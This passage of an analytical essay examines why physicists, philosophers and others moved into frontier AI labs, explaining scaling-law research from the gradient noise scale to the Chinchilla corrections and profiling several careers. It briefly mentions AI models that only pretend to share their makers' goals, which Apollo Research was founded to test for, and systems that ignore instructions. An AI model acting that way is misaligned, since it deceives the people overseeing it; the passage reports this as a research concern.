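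He chose OpenAI because he thought new ideas, not only larger models, would matter for the next advances. He also compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project as the place where physicists now went. He meant that the important work was happening there, and did not intend the comparison as a warning.

Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked him whether physicists were moving into AI because of herd behaviour or a real fit between the fields, and he said both. He added that physicists who left academia had often gone into quantitative finance, and later into data science. A physicist who chooses a frontier lab over a trading firm does enlarge the supply of AI staff, but she was leaving physics anyway, and an interesting problem may be enough to make her choose the lab.

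Shunyu Yao decided to move into AI before he chose a lab. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) writes that he left theoretical physics mostly to find a direction with "more chances for young people". Physics had gone many years without enough new experiments, which made it hard to judge whether a theory was important. He considered quantum computing, but thought its progress depended mainly on building better hardware. AI reminded him of the early study of heat, when experimenters found useful laws without knowing what heat was. TMTPost quotes him as saying that nobody would call his doctoral papers bad, but that he felt they had had almost no influence on the world.

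Yao spent two weeks as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley before joining Anthropic on 1 October 2024. He enjoyed seeing his research improve a frontier model immediately, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later he left for Google DeepMind. He attributed about 40% of that decision to his objection to Anthropic's statements about China, and said the rest involved internal information he couldn't share. He also wanted experience at more than one lab.

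Nothing in Yao's account suggests that the AI risk argument brought him into the field. Anthropic may still have helped to bring him in, because he calls it one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. A lab founded for safety reasons can enlarge the workforce by training outsiders who don't share those reasons, some of whom then take their skills to a competitor. Yao would count as a net addition only if neither Google DeepMind nor another frontier lab would have hired him in 2024.

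Maissam Barkeshli, a theoretical physicist, joined Anthropic in July 2026. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, an article by 张 about professors leaving American universities for AI companies, lists his move but doesn't quote him. 张 attributes such departures in general to the computing power that leading AI research requires and most universities cannot afford. That may be why Barkeshli moved, but this general explanation doesn't establish his own motive.

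Two other physicists in TMTPost's feature seem to have had the same mixture of ambition and impatience. Misha Laskin was finishing a doctorate at the University of Chicago when AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He had begun to worry that he might wait decades to learn whether his research mattered. He retrained at Berkeley and later worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini models. AlphaGo also drew Jiang Xu's attention to AI. He felt he had been born about a hundred years too late for physics. He taught himself machine learning, found a job in Silicon Valley and moved to OpenAI a year later.

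### What the stated motives can establish

The table sorts the reasons the seven main figures have given for entering AI. "Prospects" means a better chance of doing important work. A dash means the person did not give that reason in the accounts above.

| Physicist | AI risk | Curiosity | Prospects | Friends | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Later, for joining OpenAI | Yes | Yes | — | — |
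| Jared Kaplan | Later, for founding Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Sam McCandlish | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Kaplan helped recruit him | Unknown |
| Tom Henighan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dan Roberts | — | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Shunyu Yao | — | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The empty column for pay is the least believable part of the table, because people seldom volunteer that they changed career for money. The sums have also changed enormously. In 2017 Amodei, then at a non-profit, told Wiblin that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI. By November 2026, according to TMTPost, the top of the price range for Anthropic's share sale valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. A physicist weighing an offer from Anthropic that year faced a very different choice from Kaplan's in 2018.

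The audience also affects what people choose to emphasise. Amodei talked about Kurzweil and AlexNet to start-up founders, and about safety to 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute, both of which work on AI risk. Roberts was speaking on his employer's podcast and joked that he should represent his new company. Anthropic published the founders' conversation itself, and it benefits when they describe starting the company as a duty, because it sells its models partly on their safety. Kaplan still said in that conversation that he entered AI because he was bored and liked his friends, and this unflattering answer is more credible than a noble one would have been.

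People can also misremember a vague early interest as a conviction, but Amodei's accounts are fairly reliable on this point. He gave the same reason for leaving neuroscience in 2017 and in 2023, although GPT-3 and ChatGPT had appeared between the two accounts.

People's current worries about AI risk are an especially poor guide to why they joined an AI company. In another transcript of the founders' conversation that Anthropic published, one founder says that people often join out of scientific curiosity about AI, and that rapid progress then convinces them the technology needs to be understood and made safe. If this is common, counting the physicists at Anthropic who worry about AI risk today would greatly overstate how many joined because of it.

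These accounts also include no physicists who stayed in physics. Some may have read Yudkowsky in 2005 and kept working on string theory, while others may have turned down a frontier lab because they thought its work was dangerous. To compare those who refused with those who joined, a researcher would need to interview whole groups of physicists, such as everyone who finished a doctorate in McCandlish's department in the same few years, and ask those who stayed in physics which offers they had refused and why.

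## The scaling-law research and whether it needed these physicists

Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Dario Amodei filled four jobs at OpenAI, but they may have enlarged the frontier workforce by many more than four people. They helped to show that a language model improves predictably as it grows, and OpenAI used that result to justify training GPT-3. Their research may have brought forward very large models, and the jobs those models created, by months or years. It made little difference, though, if other people would have done the same work at about the same time.

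### Noise in the gradient

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates the *gradient*, which shows how changing each parameter would change the model's error on them. A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient, because a few untypical examples affect it less, but requires more computation. Larger batches can also speed up training, because many chips can share the work on one batch, whereas the steps have to happen one after another.

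McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, looked for a way to predict how large a batch is worth using. They defined the *gradient noise scale*, in its simpler form, as

**B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²**

G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and |G|² is its squared length. The numerator, tr(Σ), measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next, summed over all the parameters. The noise scale is small when most examples would change the parameters in similar ways and large when those changes differ widely.

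A step with batch size B then achieves a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the improvement that a perfect gradient would give. If the noise scale B_noise is 1,000, a batch of 100 examples achieves about 9% of that improvement, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves about 91%. Increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 makes each step more than five times as useful, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 less than doubles the benefit, so most of the extra computation is wasted.

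A lab can measure the noise scale during a single training run with little extra computation. McCandlish and his co-authors compared it with the largest efficient batch size in tasks ranging from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. It gave the right order of magnitude, even though that batch size varied from 20 for a simple image model to more than 10 million for Dota. The Dota figure is only a lower bound because they couldn't feasibly run a full test on the hardest version of the game. They also acknowledged that their derivation made "many unfounded assumptions" and that earlier researchers had used similar measures.

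### The power laws of 2020

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with scale. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the ones that represent the vocabulary. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To isolate the effect of size, they trained each model on the whole collection until it had almost stopped improving. The results followed a *power law*, which appears as a straight line when both axes of a graph are logarithmic:

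**L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076**

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of about 16%. For example, the formula gives a loss of 2.38 for 1 billion parameters and 1.99 for 10 billion, so the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 9% to 14%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, so adding parameters brings diminishing but predictable returns.

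The laws for data and computing power have the same form. They are L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095 and L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050, where D is the number of tokens and C is the amount of computation. Ten times the data cuts the loss by about 20%, and ten times the computation cuts it by about 11%. Each law applies only when nothing else limits the model, and the law for computation assumes that the lab divides computation optimally between a larger model and more text.

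Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra computation should go into training larger models. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is the amount of computation, so a lab with ten times the computing power should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. The model's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold affected the loss only slightly.

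"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compared its equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following its molecules. But the paper had no theory to explain why the equations worked. It also predicted that its laws would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, so at least one had to fail by then.

### From the formula to GPT-3

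Four months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling study and ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited the smooth fall in loss as a reason to expect a much larger model to learn new tasks better.

OpenAI also followed the advice about dividing computation between model size and training data, and trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". One smaller version of GPT-3, with about 3 billion parameters, was nearly ten times the size of the earlier RoBERTa-Large but took about the same computing power to train. The noise scale helped OpenAI choose the batch size. Both of the physicists' papers therefore affected how OpenAI built GPT-3. The loss stayed close to the predicted line over a further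 hundredfold increase in computation.

OpenAI could calculate from the scaling-law trend line that a larger model would predict text better, but not what GPT-3 would be able to do. Amodei told Patel that the average loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that it was very hard to predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. OpenAI therefore had to bet that better text prediction would be worth the money.

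The physicists worked with others on the scaling study. Kaplan and McCandlish led it and Amodei guided it, while Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford developed the efficient software used to train the models. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one workshop participant compared such projects to particle-accelerator experiments, because both need many people with different kinds of expertise.

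### The correction

Other labs copied OpenAI's approach. By 2021 several had trained models with 178 billion to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI had used for GPT-3. One of these models was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, credited Kaplan and colleagues with discovering the power law but reported that Gopher did worse than the trend predicted. It suggested that either Gopher had been trained too little or the law was breaking down.

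*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that too little training was a large part of the problem. The team trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, a lab should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, and it beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

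Their formula for the loss was

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3 could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the smaller model's loss would be only about 2% lower than GPT-3's. But because returns diminish so steeply, a lab using Chinchilla's ratio could have matched GPT-3's loss with roughly half the computation.

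Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the discrepancy mainly on the *learning rate*, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule however long training lasted. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan team's method and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results for one of the two text collections they used.

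| Method | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size for ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shorten the initial period of low learning rates | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also match the later fall in the learning rate to the length of training | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with no later fall in the learning rate | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

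The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference. The last layer mattered more because it accounts for most of the computation in the smallest models but only about a tenth in the larger ones. Kaplan's team had noticed that their batches were too large for small models, and they used the theory from the 2018 paper to adjust their raw exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. This removed some of the error, but not enough.

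Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate results for models as small as those in the 2020 study, and left out the vocabulary parameters, as Kaplan's team had. This produced exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. In their view, the conflicting advice had led labs to use vast amounts of computation inefficiently.

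The Chinchilla study also had errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the constants and margins of error from one of the study's three methods. The corrected constants give an exponent of 0.51 for model size instead of 0.46, which better fits the rule of equal growth.

Labs still use scaling laws, but they no longer treat the Chinchilla ratio as a target. That ratio minimises only the compute used in training. A smaller model needs less compute each time it is used, so developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla exponents with the way Kaplan's formula linked model size and data. On one large set of training runs, the combined law had about a third of the Chinchilla law's error in predicting the loss of larger models, though it was barely more accurate on the most distant predictions. Physicists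 are still trying to explain scaling laws. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), for instance, applies a method that physicists developed to study how a system's behaviour changes with scale.

### Who else had found the pattern

The main discovery did not depend on OpenAI. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper from Baidu by Hestness, Narang and colleagues, reported power laws more than two years before OpenAI's scaling study. The researchers trained models on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. A better model design lowered the error but didn't make it fall faster as the data grew. In language modelling, the error fell with an exponent of about 0.066 for models that predicted words and 0.094 for models that predicted characters. OpenAI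 later found 0.095 for tokens.

The Baidu team also suggested that companies could use the result to calculate in advance how much computing power a given accuracy would require, and then decide what hardware to build. They cited theoretical work from 1992 that had used methods from statistical physics to predict power laws, though with much steeper slopes than the team observed.

But Baidu's research was not wholly independent of Amodei. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which described the speech recogniser he had worked on there, reported how performance changed with model size and the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues cited it as an earlier example of a power law, and the two teams shared at least one member, Gregory Diamos. Amodei told Patel that he had simply tried adding layers, data and training time, and kept seeing the same patterns. He thought the assignment helped because Baidu wanted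 the best possible speech recogniser, whereas postdoctoral researchers are expected to come up with something clever and new.

In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's study, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) presented a law that covered model size and data together. Its core was the same sum of three terms that DeepMind later used for Chinchilla, including a term for the loss that no model can remove. The researchers tested the law on six image datasets and three text datasets. On the two main datasets, they could predict the full model's error to within about 5% from models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. But their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, and they did not work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data.

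Physicists at Google worked on the theory of scaling, but their research is weaker evidence that others would have discovered the scaling laws. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) came out after GPT-3, and Kaplan co-wrote it. Its acknowledgements thank McCandlish, Henighan and Rosenfeld. Google clearly had people with the right training, but the paper isn't evidence of what they would have done without the group at OpenAI.

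The discovery also didn't require much physics. McCandlish and his co-authors described their contribution as "a mix of fairly elementary theory and extensive empirical testing". When Amodei and Midha discussed why four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had backgrounds in physics, Amodei said that talented generalists can often outperform experienced specialists in a young, fast-moving field, and that physics was one place to find them. He didn't mention any special knowledge that physicists had.

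### What OpenAI added, and how long it might have taken without them

OpenAI added a much wider range of measurements, a scaling law for computing power and a rule for allocating that power. The rule was wrong and overstated the advantage of giant models. OpenAI's more distinctive contribution was to act on the results. Baidu's finding had been public for over two years, and neither Baidu nor anyone else had used it to justify a language model on the scale of GPT-3. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had run out of memory on their processors when they tried to train their largest models.

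Many researchers doubted that such a model would be worth building. Brown and colleagues quoted a recent paper which argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", because doubling the size of a model had improved its score on one difficult language test by only 1.5%. Amodei recalled similar scepticism about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which could translate after seeing a few examples. Some people dismissed it because it translated badly, but he and his colleagues thought it was a start they could build on by making the model larger.

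Amodei's confidence in scaling came before the 2020 formula, and some of it came from people who were not physicists. Shortly before OpenAI started, Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn". Radford's work on GPT-1, the first GPT model, convinced him that language was the right thing to scale. Sutskever was already asking for far more hardware in 2017. Without the four physicists, OpenAI would still have had Sutskever, Radford and GPT-1, but perhaps nobody with both Amodei's authority over research and a graph to show that money spent on scaling would not be wasted.

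Other companies were also enlarging their models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia then reached 8 billion and Google 11 billion, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion. The largest model had grown about elevenfold in a year. At that pace, somebody would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, roughly eight months after it appeared. But each tenfold increase costs much more than the last, and companies might have slowed down without a scaling law to justify the expense. If the largest model had only doubled in size each year after February 2020, it would have reached 175 billion in mid-2023, about three years after GPT-3.

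A long delay is plausible if the obstacle was persuading a company to spend the money. The Baidu result suggests that publishing a power law was not enough to do that. Kaplan and colleagues turned one into a spending plan, and a senior physicist at the same company already believed in it. Once GPT-3 had worked, DeepMind and others trained models of similar or greater size on almost the same amount of text, so a delay at OpenAI would probably have delayed them too. The formula also reduced the risk of later projects. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish had left by then, so the method no longer depended on them.

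A short delay is more likely if competition was already pushing companies towards larger models. Four organisations had raised the record for model size in about a year, three of them without OpenAI's formula. Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a better equation, which a lab could have used to plan a larger training run. That lab might also have avoided OpenAI's mistake and matched GPT-3 with a model of perhaps 35 billion parameters, only twice the size of Microsoft's. Microsoft could have built one within months, given enough text and a reason to train for longer.

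The second case is stronger for the discovery, and the first is stronger for the decision to spend. Without these physicists, a delay of several months to a year and a half seems more likely than one of three years, because many companies were competing and the equations were already public. Even that estimate depends mostly on Amodei's absence. Removing only Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan would probably have caused a shorter delay, since Amodei believed in larger models before they measured the effect. Not all of the delay would count as an effect of safety concerns, because Kaplan entered AI out of boredom and friendship, and Amodei entered before any lab founded for safety reasons existed.

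A few months could still make a large difference to the number of jobs. Suppose the frontier workforce doubles every year and that everything, including investment and hiring, would have happened eight months later without these physicists. The workforce at any date would then be about 37% smaller. If growth later slowed or stopped, the gap would shrink as the delayed labs caught up. In the hiring model, the physicists would have added far more jobs through the posts that investors funded because of GPT-3 than through the four posts they filled.

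## Career accounts: people from charity evaluation, philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience

Several people who came to AI from charity work, finance or mathematics say they moved because they were worried about AI risk, but none of the physicists gave that reason for leaving physics. Some of the non-physicists also describe a doctorate they gave up or a job offer they turned down, which makes it easier to guess what they would otherwise have done.

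These people are far from a random sample. Nick Joseph and Holden Karnofsky told their stories to 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk and had helped steer Joseph's career. Neel Nanda, Ryan Kidd and Marius Hobbhahn gave theirs to a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grant-maker published them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post urging more people to recruit and train others, and admitted partly cherry-picking them. Claude wrote the post's summaries of Kidd's and Hobbhahn's careers. Joe Carlsmith explained his move in an essay, and Jacob Tsimerman's move made the news because he had just won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

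All seven acted on the AI risk argument and found work they wanted. Someone who heard it and stayed in economics, or who gave up after a lab's first rejection, would be unlikely to appear in any of these places. Refusals seldom become public, although *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) mentions one by Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, who wrote in May 2026 that he would never work for a big technology company. The seven careers can show how the argument leads someone to a frontier lab, but any estimate of how often it does would be far too high if it were based on them.

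### Nick Joseph

Joseph went from evaluating charities to running Anthropic's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its language models. He described this career path in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2024.

He started as an intern at GiveWell, and planned to take a doctorate in economics and work on global poverty. A few people there told him he should worry about AI instead, because superintelligent systems would arrive at some point and could be very dangerous. He left that summer thinking "these people are crazy", and his family couldn't understand why he was considering it. But he kept arguing with people who held this view, and each time he felt he had lost the debate, though he wasn't fully convinced.

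After a few years he decided that the case was strong enough for him to work in AI. By then he had also found that an economics doctorate was a longer and less promising way to reduce poverty than he had expected, so he might have given up that plan anyway. But he mentions no other attraction to AI, such as the curiosity about intelligence that Amodei and Roberts described, so the AI risk argument probably did cause him to change field.

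His first job in AI was at Vicarious, a company that had set out to build AGI but shifted towards robotics. He worked on computer vision and spent years on locating objects so that a robot could pick them up and drop them in a box. This was capabilities work, though not at a frontier lab, and he saw it as a way to learn machine-learning research.

Staff at 80,000 Hours had already encouraged Joseph towards AI around the time of his GiveWell internship, in short coaching sessions at an effective altruism conference. They then contacted him again and pressed him to work directly on safety. Joseph says he would otherwise have been happy to go on learning about AI for a while, so the contact changed when he moved into safety and what kind of work he did, but not his field.

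He applied to OpenAI's safety team because he thought it was producing by far the best safety research. OpenAI rejected him twice. Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers, and he summarized papers for a newsletter run by the researcher Rohin Shah. OpenAI hired him on his third attempt.

Whether Joseph displaced anyone depends on why his first two applications failed. If OpenAI hired everyone who met its standard, as Amodei's description of its hiring in 2017 suggests, Joseph added one person to its staff once he had improved enough. If the team had only one vacancy, he took it from another applicant, who probably also cared about safety and may have found a job at another lab.

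Joseph spent about eight months on the safety team, mostly studying language models that write code. He found them frightening, because a model that can write code is a first step towards AI that improves itself, and he wanted to know how quickly they would progress. He also found the work "shockingly easy" after robotics, since training a model on code with sufficient computing power was enough for it to write code. The project shows how safety and capabilities work can overlap, because a researcher who trains code models to find out how good they can become also learns how to build good ones.

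Then the leaders of the safety team left OpenAI, most of them to start Anthropic. Joseph went too, because safety had been his main reason for joining OpenAI and he shared their values. Anthropic had no code yet, and everyone was building the software needed to train models. Joseph found that his strength relative to his colleagues was making training efficient. This was capabilities work, since a lab that trains faster gets a better model from the same chips. He later took over the pre-training team when it had five members, and by May 2024 he managed more than 40 people.

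The AI risk argument therefore led him from economics into AI, from robotics to a safety team, and from OpenAI to Anthropic. But he moved from safety to capabilities because a new company needed efficient training software and he was good at writing it.

Without the argument, Joseph would probably have become an economist or worked in another field outside AI. He was probably a net addition to the frontier workforce, because suitable people were scarce when he arrived. He estimates that only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, and he said in 2024 that people and time were Anthropic's main bottlenecks. Anthropic's founders included the main researchers behind the scaling laws, so it would still have trained Claude without him, but perhaps more slowly.

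### Two grant-makers who joined Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, where Joseph first heard the argument. He then co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, which has funded 80,000 Hours. Organisations he built or supported influenced Joseph at two points, and they influenced many other people. Karnofsky may well have brought more people into frontier labs through these organisations than by joining Anthropic himself in 2025.

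He gave his reasons to Wiblin that July. AI safety had once consisted largely of theorising and trying to persuade people that the problem was real, but he now saw a great deal of practical work with clear goals, and he listed 39 projects he wanted someone to take on. His other reason was that he had a large financial stake in Anthropic wherever he worked, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and co-founder. Charities can offer independence from the AI companies, but nobody would have regarded him as independent, and he thought they would be right not to.

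That second reason applies to almost nobody else. Karnofsky had already been working on AI risk for years because it concerned him, and his marriage then helped determine his employer. Otherwise he would most likely have worked on AI safety at a non-profit. He joined Anthropic to help with safety, and because his background was in management and grant-making rather than engineering, he may not have enlarged its technical staff at all.

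When Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out of the race, Karnofsky considered a broader case in which everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work. He expected progress to slow slightly, mainly because fewer talented people would be working on capabilities, although he thought the overall result would be bad. He was guessing and has a stake in the answer, but he knows many of these people and was acknowledging that worry about safety has led some of them to do capabilities work.

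Carlsmith trained in philosophy and joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019. His team investigated how soon very capable AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls that he had hoped for years to find time to work out what he thought about AI. He says the job also gave him an even better version of the philosophical career he had dreamed of as a graduate student, with fewer academic constraints. His alternative in 2019 was therefore probably a university post in philosophy.

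In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave and what character it should have. In his essay he takes seriously the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and that better instructions would do little about those. He thought the job was still worth trying, because even an obedient system could cause disaster by following badly chosen instructions, and because the line between obeying and disobeying may be unclear. He also wanted to see AI development at first hand after writing about it from a distance.

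The stated purpose of this work is safety, but it probably also helps Anthropic commercially, since customers prefer a model with a dependable and pleasant character. Carlsmith probably did not displace a machine-learning engineer. If Anthropic had not hired him, it might have given the role to another philosopher or safety researcher, or spread the work among its existing staff.

Carlsmith also discusses the complaint that Anthropic is already absorbing too much of the AI safety community's talent. He considers this a real concern and accepts that he is adding to it. When someone like him moves from a funder or charity to a lab, the lab's staff can grow without more people working on AI risk. The AI risk argument first drew him out of academic philosophy, but he did not join the frontier workforce until nearly seven years later.

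Both men were more open about money than the physicists. Neither gave pay as a reason for moving, but Carlsmith warned that a high salary and Anthropic shares could distort his judgement. He planned to keep his living costs and commitments low enough that he could afford to resign and to lose money on the shares.

### Nanda and Tsimerman, who both tried or considered finance

Nanda had the most concrete alternative career plan of anyone in this section. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says he came across effective altruism at 14, through a Harry Potter story that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote to teach clear reasoning. He joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours told him he didn't need to be certain about a lifelong career before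 trying something. The organisation also introduced him to people doing practical research at the labs.

When he graduated in 2020, the pandemic had made a master's degree unappealing, and he nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. He decided this was too cautious and instead spent a year on three AI safety internships. The first, at the Future of Humanity Institute, was theoretical, and he thought it was of little use. At DeepMind he learned practical skills and began to see AI safety as a realistic career. He had to do the third, at a Berkeley research centre, remotely with an eight-hour time difference, and it did not suit him. Anthropic then offered him a job under Chris Olah, where he studied the calculations inside AI models. He now does safety research at Google DeepMind.

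Nanda, like Amodei before AlexNet, had known the argument for years without going into AI. He moved into the field after he met people doing the work and had an easy way to try it. Otherwise he would almost certainly have gone to Jane Street in 2020. He might still have joined a frontier lab later, as pay in AI rose and other people left trading firms for it, so his net addition to the frontier workforce could be some years of work rather than a whole career. His decision benefited safety work at two labs.

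As a graduate student at Princeton, Tsimerman spent two months as an intern at Jane Street and worked part-time for another investment firm, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He rejected finance because he preferred the freedom of long research projects. He became a professor at the University of Toronto and helped prove the André–Oort conjecture, a major problem linking geometry and number theory. On 23 July 2026, minutes after receiving the Fields Medal, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Tiku reports that he took leave from his university rather than resigning.

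Tsimerman had watched AI's progress with growing alarm for about a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026), and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on how AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. He chose to work at a company because he thought a machine-learning lab was the best place for him to work on safety, he told the *Toronto Star* in remarks repeated in BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026).

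But he had another reason to leave mathematics. Shortly before the announcement, he told Quanta Magazine that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared the careers they were training for might not exist. He had always enjoyed solving hard problems and being the first to solve them, and he doubted the work would mean as much to him if machines could always do it better. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, quoted by BetaKit, suggested that competition might be part of the reason, since a Fields medallist has no larger prize in mathematics left to win.

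The two motives are hard to separate because rapid progress in AI strengthened both. Still, a mathematician who only wanted a new challenge could have joined a team that trains models to prove theorems. Tsimerman chose safety, and had already shifted his research towards it while he was a professor. Without an offer from OpenAI, he would probably have continued that research at a university or a charity. If so, OpenAI gained a safety researcher, but AI safety as a whole gained little beyond the work he could do only with OpenAI's models and colleagues.

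Tsimerman's contribution to OpenAI may also be brief. In September 2026 he announced that he was co-founding, and would be scientific director of, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which is independent of any company. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant mentions whether he would keep his position at OpenAI. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area for a semester to learn from the people who develop the most advanced models. If even two or three of the professors later join frontier labs, the institute will have brought in more people than Tsimerman's move did.

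### From the study of the brain to AI

Dario Amodei is the clearest example of someone who moved from neuroscience to a frontier lab. He moved mainly because he wanted to understand intelligence, rather than because of the AI risk argument.

Hobbhahn took a more direct route from the argument to AI, though he came from cognitive science, which overlaps with neuroscience. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI. He studied for a computer science degree alongside cognitive science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 a charitable fund paid him to do safety research on the side, which removed his worries about affording it.

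He paused his doctorate in early 2023 to join MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. While there, he concluded that the biggest danger was a model that only pretended to share its makers' goals, and that nobody was testing for this. He founded Apollo Research to run such tests. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* quotes him as saying that the organisation "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

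Hobbhahn is barely a field switcher, because he started learning computer science as an undergraduate and never had a career in cognitive science. A count of people who changed field may also omit a student who reads a book about AI risk at 18, even if the book determined everything she studied afterwards. Hobbhahn didn't join a frontier lab either. If he would otherwise have taken a machine-learning job at one, the argument about AI risk reduced the frontier workforce by one person, unless the lab hired someone else.

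### Ryan Kidd, who left physics but did not join a lab

Kidd left physics because of AI risk but didn't join an AI company. He had read Yudkowsky at school but didn't expect very capable AI soon. During his physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, he helped run its effective altruism group. His interests moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after he read *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. He ranks the student group first among his influences and the book second.

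He took an introductory course on AI safety and applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes. He then joined the pilot of MATS. While still a participant, he sent one of its organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme, and the organisers invited him to join them. He has led it with Christian Smith since late 2022.

Without the AI risk argument, Kidd would probably have stayed in physics or worked on climate change or nuclear war. Safety concerns caused him to change field, but he did not join a frontier lab. His work may still have affected the labs' staffing far more than a job at one of them would have, because MATS trains people who can go on to work at frontier labs, as well as at charities or organisations such as Apollo. Trainees who join a lab add to the frontier workforce only if they would not have reached one by another route.

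### From safety teams to capabilities work

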